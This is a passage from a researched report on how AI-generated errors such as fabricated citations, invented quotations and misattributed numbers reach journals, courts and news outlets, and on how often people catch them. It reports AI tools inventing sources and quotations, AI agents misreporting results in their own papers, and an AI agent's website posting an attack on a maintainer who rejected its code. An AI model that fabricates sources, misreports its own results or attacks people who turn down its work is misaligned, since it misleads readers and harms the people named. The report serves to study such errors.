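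Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, reports that Maxim Topaz began his audit after a journal asked him about a reference in his own manuscript. An AI tool had inserted it while polishing the text, and he had not noticed. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, discovered a false reference in a dental journal because Google Scholar notified him of a citation of his work. The reference garbled the title of one of his preprints, a mistake few other readers would have recognised. He reported it in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. According to Bove, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been retracted when Topaz and colleagues did their audit.

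### Court filings and official reports

Courts are more likely than journals to catch an invented reference, because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up the cited ruling and the judge may do so too. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

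The database had 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Bove gives 1,459 for late May 2026, and a blog post by the company Vaquill (2026) gives 2,184 for 10 October, of which 1,492 are from the United States. Both increases work out to about five new cases a day, so the rate seems to have been fairly steady during 2026. Before Charlotin started the project in 2025, there were two or three new cases a month.

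This record has the opposite gap to the audits of papers. It lists only errors that somebody caught, so it can't give a miss rate either. Part of the growth may also come from judges and lawyers now checking more carefully.

Errors can remain in a document after a partial check. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Seven quotations in the filed brief either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The clerk may have overlooked these seven, or Claude may have added them during the corrections.

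Asking an AI system whether its references are real may not be much more reliable. *GhostCite* tested 13 language models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 references, half of them invalid. On average, the models judged only 38% correctly, which is worse than guessing, although the researchers could not be sure that the models' search tools were fully working.

Ansari mentions two official documents with fabricated citations. One was a report for the Australian government, for which the consulting firm Deloitte Australia had to refund A$98,000. The other was the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report, whose fabricated citations were discovered only after publication. In May 2026, the New York Times found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI. Rosenbaum had disclosed in the acknowledgements that he used AI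 tools.

These cases don't show how common such errors are in official reports. Zhao and colleagues think the problem is worse in other fields than their figures for science suggest, because science has better indexes and stricter citation habits than most other fields.

### Real sources and real numbers in the wrong place

Ansari acknowledges that these audits would miss real papers cited for claims they don't contain. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, warn that in medicine such citations can distort clinical recommendations just as fabricated ones can. In the *GhostCite* survey, 13 of 75 AI users admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them, which is an obvious way for these errors to enter a paper.

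Measuring how many fabricated references get into print would be much harder than searching for titles, and would also require a comparison with older papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) cites an estimate that about a quarter of references in medical journals contain an error, so human carelessness accounts for many mistakes.

A number can also be real but misattributed. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined research papers that AI agents had written after running their own experiments. The agents had saved their result files, so the researchers could trace where each number came from. Annotators found that 158 of 211 reported results matched the right entry in the files. Of the 53 unsupported results, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run, and six did not appear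 in the files at all. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

| What the paper reported | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation from a different run |
| An accuracy score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The run it was supposed to improve on |
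| An overhead of 1.57 times | A log entry saying that a step took 1.57 seconds |

Searching the files for the reported number is a poor test because misattributed numbers are in the files too. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files. The program repeats the comparison with slightly altered numbers and certifies the original only if it fits better than all of them. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct. But it certified fewer than a quarter of all the results, and most of those it left uncertified were also correct. Claude Opus 5.5, a recent language model given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted nearly all the correct numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

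People can miss these errors even with the files in front of them. Two annotators agreed on 94% of the 48 claims that both labelled. But when one of them relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the first answers, five labels changed, all toward "wrong source". The annotator had probably overlooked some misattributions the first time.

These papers came from a test of AI agents, and no journal had reviewed them, so the study can't show how many such errors get into print. Reviewers would be at a disadvantage, though, because they often see only the finished paper, and they couldn't learn from it that the 1.57 was a time in seconds.

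## News organisations that published AI-written text with errors

Most news organisations have editors who check text before publication, so when an AI-written error reaches readers, people can often work out which check failed. Journalists and publishers have described several such cases in detail.

### Stories that people had reviewed

In November 2022, the technology website CNET began using its own AI system to help write short explainers on personal finance. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the AI's drafts. CNET published 77 of these stories, and its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said a human editor had reviewed, fact-checked and edited all of them, according to Windows Central's *CNET proves the point*.

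In January 2023, the website Futurism reported that CNET was quietly using AI, and then found errors in a CNET explainer on compound interest. According to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*, the explainer suggested that someone who deposited $10,000 at 3% annual interest would earn $10,300 in a year. The saver would actually earn $300 and have a balance of $10,300. An editor who did the sum would also have got $10,300, which may have made the wrong word, "earn", harder to notice. InsideHook's *CNET’s AI-Assisted Articles Are Making Big Mistakes* dates the explainer to 12 January and the correction to 16 January.

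CNET then audited its AI-assisted stories and corrected 41 of the 77, or 53%, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Only a few needed substantial changes. Others had incomplete company names, transposed digits or vague wording. A handful contained sentences that closely resembled other publications' text. CNET said that in those cases either the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the resemblance.

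The CNET audit is unusual among newsroom cases because the total number of stories checked is known. Editors found something to correct in more than half of the stories that CNET had already approved. As with the audits of published papers, the share of errors that editors originally missed can't be calculated, because nobody recorded what they had removed from the drafts. During the audit, the editors were also looking for mistakes after a public embarrassment instead of getting a story ready to publish. In the experiments on the Moses illusion, people also caught more errors when finding them was their only task.

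CNET paused the tool, moved its disclosure of AI use to where readers would see it, and added steps to flag possible misinformation.

In April 2026, the Sacramento Bee used an AI tool for an article on sexual assault allegations against the politician Eric Swalwell. The newspaper's owner, McClatchy, uses the tool to rewrite its reporters' stories for different audiences, and tells journalists that it does not add, change or invent facts. But one sentence in the article mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused Swalwell. The reporters who wrote the original story reviewed the new version and missed the mistake, according to *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review.

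Every detail in an error like this can be true of someone. One story summary in STORYSUMM had the same fault, attributing an insult to the wrong one of two men, and most checkers missed it. Reporters who remember each detail from their own notes may be especially likely to accept such a sentence.

The Bee removed the line after publication but did not publish a correction, which apparently broke McClatchy's own policy. A McClatchy executive said that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor later found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a particular statement. CJR, however, calls the fault an error. It also points out that writers have the extra work of checking the AI's versions for inaccuracies they would never have introduced themselves.

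### Quotations and events that nobody checked against the source

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library. He had rejected a code change from what seemed to be an AI agent, and a post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the Ars Technica story quoted passages from Shambaugh's blog that were not there. In one, he supposedly said it would become harder to tell human intent from machine output. The remark fit the subject so well that readers would have had no reason to doubt it without checking the blog.

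Benj Edwards, one of the story's two authors, took responsibility. He said he had been working from bed with a fever and had tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards also said his co-author had no part in the error.

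Shambaugh himself pointed out that he had never said or written the quotations. 404 Media reports that Ars Technica took the story down the same day, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later. Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, wrote in Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) that the story had broken a written policy on AI and that a review of recent work had found no other problems. By the end of the month, the site had dismissed Edwards and promised readers a guide to how it uses AI.

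Two months later, the New York Times made a similar mistake. An article of 14 April by its Canada bureau chief quoted the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre as saying in a March speech that "turncoats" who had switched parties in Parliament should resign and face a by-election. According to *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of such cases kept by the British trade publication Press Gazette, Poilievre had not used the word. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. In the April speech that the newspaper now quotes, he said voters should be able to petition to remove such members. The invented quotation was on the right topic, but it was harsher and proposed a different remedy.

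The false quotation ran on page A7 of the printed newspaper and stayed online until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. A reader appears to have flagged it on social media on 15 April, the day after publication, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. If so, the newspaper took another 16 days to correct it.

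In their note, the editors said the reporter should have checked what the AI tool returned. In May, the newspaper reminded its freelancers that they must not submit AI-generated material, although a staff member had written the article. A spokesperson told CJR that the reminder was unrelated.

Taiwan's Liberty Times reported on 12 April 2026 that two rival politicians had confronted each other at a campaign event in Taipei, but no confrontation had taken place. The reporter, Karen Tshuà, was covering two events at once and had uploaded a colleague's audio to an AI tool, asking it only for a transcript. She did not listen to the recording again before filing, according to Lingua Sinica's *Taking Liberties with AI*. One of the politicians suggested that combining audio from both events might have made the tool's errors worse. The newspaper expressed regret the next day but did not mention AI.

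All three reporters could have opened the source, but they treated the AI's output as if it were the source. People expect a transcript or a list of quotations to be a copy, so they may not think of it as AI-written text that needs checking. An editor who saw just the finished article could judge only whether the quotation or confrontation was plausible, and in each case it was.

### Text from outside the newsroom

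The Chicago Sun-Times included a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index" with its Sunday 18 May 2025 edition. The guide listed its recommended books under the names of real authors, but more than half did not exist, Fortune (2025) reports. One was *Tidewater*, a novel attributed to Isabel Allende. Some fabricated references in research papers similarly combine real names with invented works.

A freelance writer for King Features, which sold the guide to newspapers and is owned by the publisher Hearst, used AI to produce the list and did not check it. King Features said it had a policy against such use of AI and that the writer had not disclosed using it. Nobody at the Sun-Times reviewed the guide. A spokesperson for the newspaper's owner told 404 Media (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*) that the company had never reviewed inserts from King Features because it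 had wrongly assumed that a newspaper publisher would have edited them.

The chief executive, Melissa Bell, later wrote that soon after she started in September 2024, her staff asked whether to keep publishing these inserts. She approved them quickly without looking into them closely, according to Telander in *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism*. Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List* reports that The Philadelphia Inquirer also distributed the guide, and that its editor said its staff had no part in editing it either.

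Readers exposed the AI-generated summer reading list in the Chicago Sun-Times, which included books that don't exist. Their complaints spread on social media on the Tuesday, two days after publication, and the newspaper responded within hours, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*. King Features dismissed the writer, who told 404 Media that the mistake was so obvious he could not believe he had missed it (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*). The owner of the Sun-Times said it would require its own editors to oversee such material in future. The case shows how each organisation can assume that another has done the checking. It reveals little about how well people detect errors, because these errors were easy to find once someone looked.

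On 7 May 2025, Wired published a feature about couples who marry inside the video game Minecraft, by a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard. *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* (Roush, 2025) quotes the magazine's explanation that the editor did not become suspicious while working on the text, and that the writer answered notes promptly and accepted suggestions. Wired's staff became suspicious only in the days after publication, when the writer could not supply the details its payment system required. Business Insider had published first-person essays under the same name.

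Blanchard did not exist, and the work under her name was probably AI-generated. This came to light after another editor became suspicious of a strange pitch and challenged her, according to Briefly's *How AI is transforming freelance journalism*. An editor can easily improve the structure and wording of such an article without learning whether the people in it are real. A first-person essay is even harder to check, because the author is often the only source.

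The Mississippi Free Press caught a fake author in the same way in April 2026. Its opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, wrote that the column had not seemed unusual and he became suspicious only when the name on the invoice did not match. The social media links in the author's emails were dead or nonexistent, and the portrait was AI-generated. Another editor had already recognised the same author as fake before publishing anything.

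Editors catch some of the writers who use AI. A section head at a British tabloid told City AM (*Mass hallucinations*) that she receives "a blizzard" of AI-written pitches.

### Who noticed the errors

The table shows who could have caught the errors in the main cases and who eventually did.

| Publication | Last check before publication | Who noticed | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET | Editors | A rival website | Corrected after about four days |
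| Chicago Sun-Times | None at the newspaper | Readers | Statement after two days |
| Wired | An editor | Staff, after a payment problem | Explanation after about 15 weeks |
| Ars Technica | Not reported | The man quoted | Removed within two days |
| New York Times | Not reported | Apparently a reader | Corrected after 17 days |
| Sacramento Bee | Reporters of the original story | Not reported | Sentence removed, no correction |

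Outsiders found many of the errors in this table, partly because errors that editors catch before publication never become cases. A person who is misquoted has a strong reason to complain, and a book lover will recognise that a famous author never wrote a novel attributed to them. A wrong figure in a little-read financial explainer harms nobody in particular and may never be found. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent errors about living people and prominent subjects.

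The number of cases is also a poor measure of the number of errors. By September 2026, Press Gazette's list included a Financial Times column that the author had condensed with AI against the newspaper's rules, and a Wall Street Journal column whose author freely admitted using AI (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). The complaint in both cases was about the use of AI, and neither entry mentions a factual error.

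In some cases, nobody seems to have read the text closely. Tobitt mentions an article, published by the website Space Daily in April 2026, that opened with the AI announcing it now had all the verified sources it needed. The website's owner, Brown Brothers Media, says human editors now review and approve articles before publication.

Publishers' explanations tend to focus on the person who made the mistake. The New York Times said its reporter should have checked, and the Liberty Times emphasised that its reporter had corrected the story. But the accounts also include illness, two events at once and a new layer of reviewing work, each of which leaves less time or attention for checking. So does publishing a large number of stories. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter writing 50+ stories*, reports that one person produces most of the business site Quartz,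 at more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes per story, including checking.

### Answers that reach readers without an editor

When people ask an AI assistant about the news, no editor sees the answer before they do. In 2025, about 7% of people who read news online used AI assistants to get news, and 15% of those under 25 did.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published an audit of AI assistants' answers about the news in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Professional journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (Security Management, *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*).

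*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had seriously deficient sourcing, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. The headline overstates the result, because an answer can have a significant sourcing problem and still be true.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that the results were somewhat better than in an earlier BBC study, but the error rate was still high. The figures describe the 2025 versions of the four assistants, which have all changed since then. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that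 the EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly.

The journalists in the audit knew they were looking for problems, and they had no deadline for publishing the answers. An editor preparing a story also has to think about its length, structure and headline, and usually expects the reporter to have the facts right. The audit therefore can't show how many of these problems the same journalists would catch in routine editing. It probably also undercounts the problems, since even careful annotators miss errors.

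### Errors in human-written news

Newspapers made many errors long before AI. Since the 1930s, researchers have measured these errors by sending published articles to people named in them and asking what was wrong. In the first such study, by Mitchell Charnley in 1936, those people found errors in 46% of articles.

Scott Maier used the same method for 4,800 articles from 14 American newspapers, and 68% of the sources replied. They reported at least one factual error in 48% of the stories, according to *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012). The most common errors were misquotations, in 21% of stories, and inaccurate headlines, in 15%. Including "subjective" errors, such as misleading emphasis, the share was 61%, as Porlezza and Russ-Mohl note. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60% of stories and Italian sources in 52%, though only 15% of the Italian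 sources replied.

These surveys treat the source's opinion as correct, but reporters often disagree with it, and a source who regrets a remark may remember it differently. Still, mistaken complaints are unlikely to account for all the errors in the surveys, because researchers in a separate study in Ireland checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found only 25 without an error.

Maier analysed corrections at ten of the American newspapers, where sources had found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers corrected only 23 of those stories, or 1.9%, Slate reports. Only 130 sources said they had asked for a correction, which led to four corrections. Earlier research had also found that sources told newspapers about errors in only about 11% of flawed stories, according to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007).

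The number of corrections is thus a poor measure of the number of errors. The New York Times published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate's columnist argues that the number rose because the newspaper made it easier for readers to report mistakes, not because it became less accurate. The list of AI cases has the same problem. If people misrepresented by AI-written news complain as rarely as Maier's sources did, most such errors are still unreported. However, editors may take an AI error more seriously than an ordinary one because it embarrasses them more.

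The 48% of newspaper stories with factual errors and the 45% of AI answers with significant problems can't be fairly compared. The newspaper figure includes misspelled names and wrong job titles, most of them minor, while the EBU's journalists counted only significant problems, including poor sourcing. A fair comparison would need the same people to check human-written and AI-written news by the same rules.

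Human and AI errors also differ in kind, which affects how easy they are to spot. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, classified 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published from 2020 to 2023.

| Type of error | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name of a person, place or organisation | 57 | Washington State instead of Oregon |
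| Wrong character with the same sound | 23 | Two spellings of the surname Honda |
| Other wrong word | 41 | Sales instead of operating profit |
| Wrong value or date | 53 | 30 million yen instead of 35 million |
| Wrong number of digits | 15 | 2 tons instead of 20,000 |
| Wrong unit or period | 11 | Per barrel instead of per gallon |
| Whole phrase wrong | 30 | Sanctions on one firm instead of criticism of another |
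| Grammatical error | 4 | A garbled date |

Same-sound characters, lost digits and wrong units account for 49 of the 234 corrections, or 21%. The researchers looked for the same mistakes in 620 wrong answers by language models and found only one. The models' wrong numbers usually had the right number of digits. Some of the wrong answers came from a dataset whose makers had deliberately induced the errors, so the contrast may be weaker in ordinary use. If the contrast holds, an editor's habit of looking for missing zeros and misspelled names would help little with AI-written text, where a wrong number is more likely to be believable.

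Iwamoto and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, could find errors in human-written articles without looking anything up. Its F1 score for identifying the incorrect words was 52% on articles with planted errors, but 17% on 147 errors that Nikkei had corrected. Nikkei's own staff had presumably read those articles before publication and missed the same errors. The model had no access to notes, recordings or press releases, which an editor would need to catch many of the errors.
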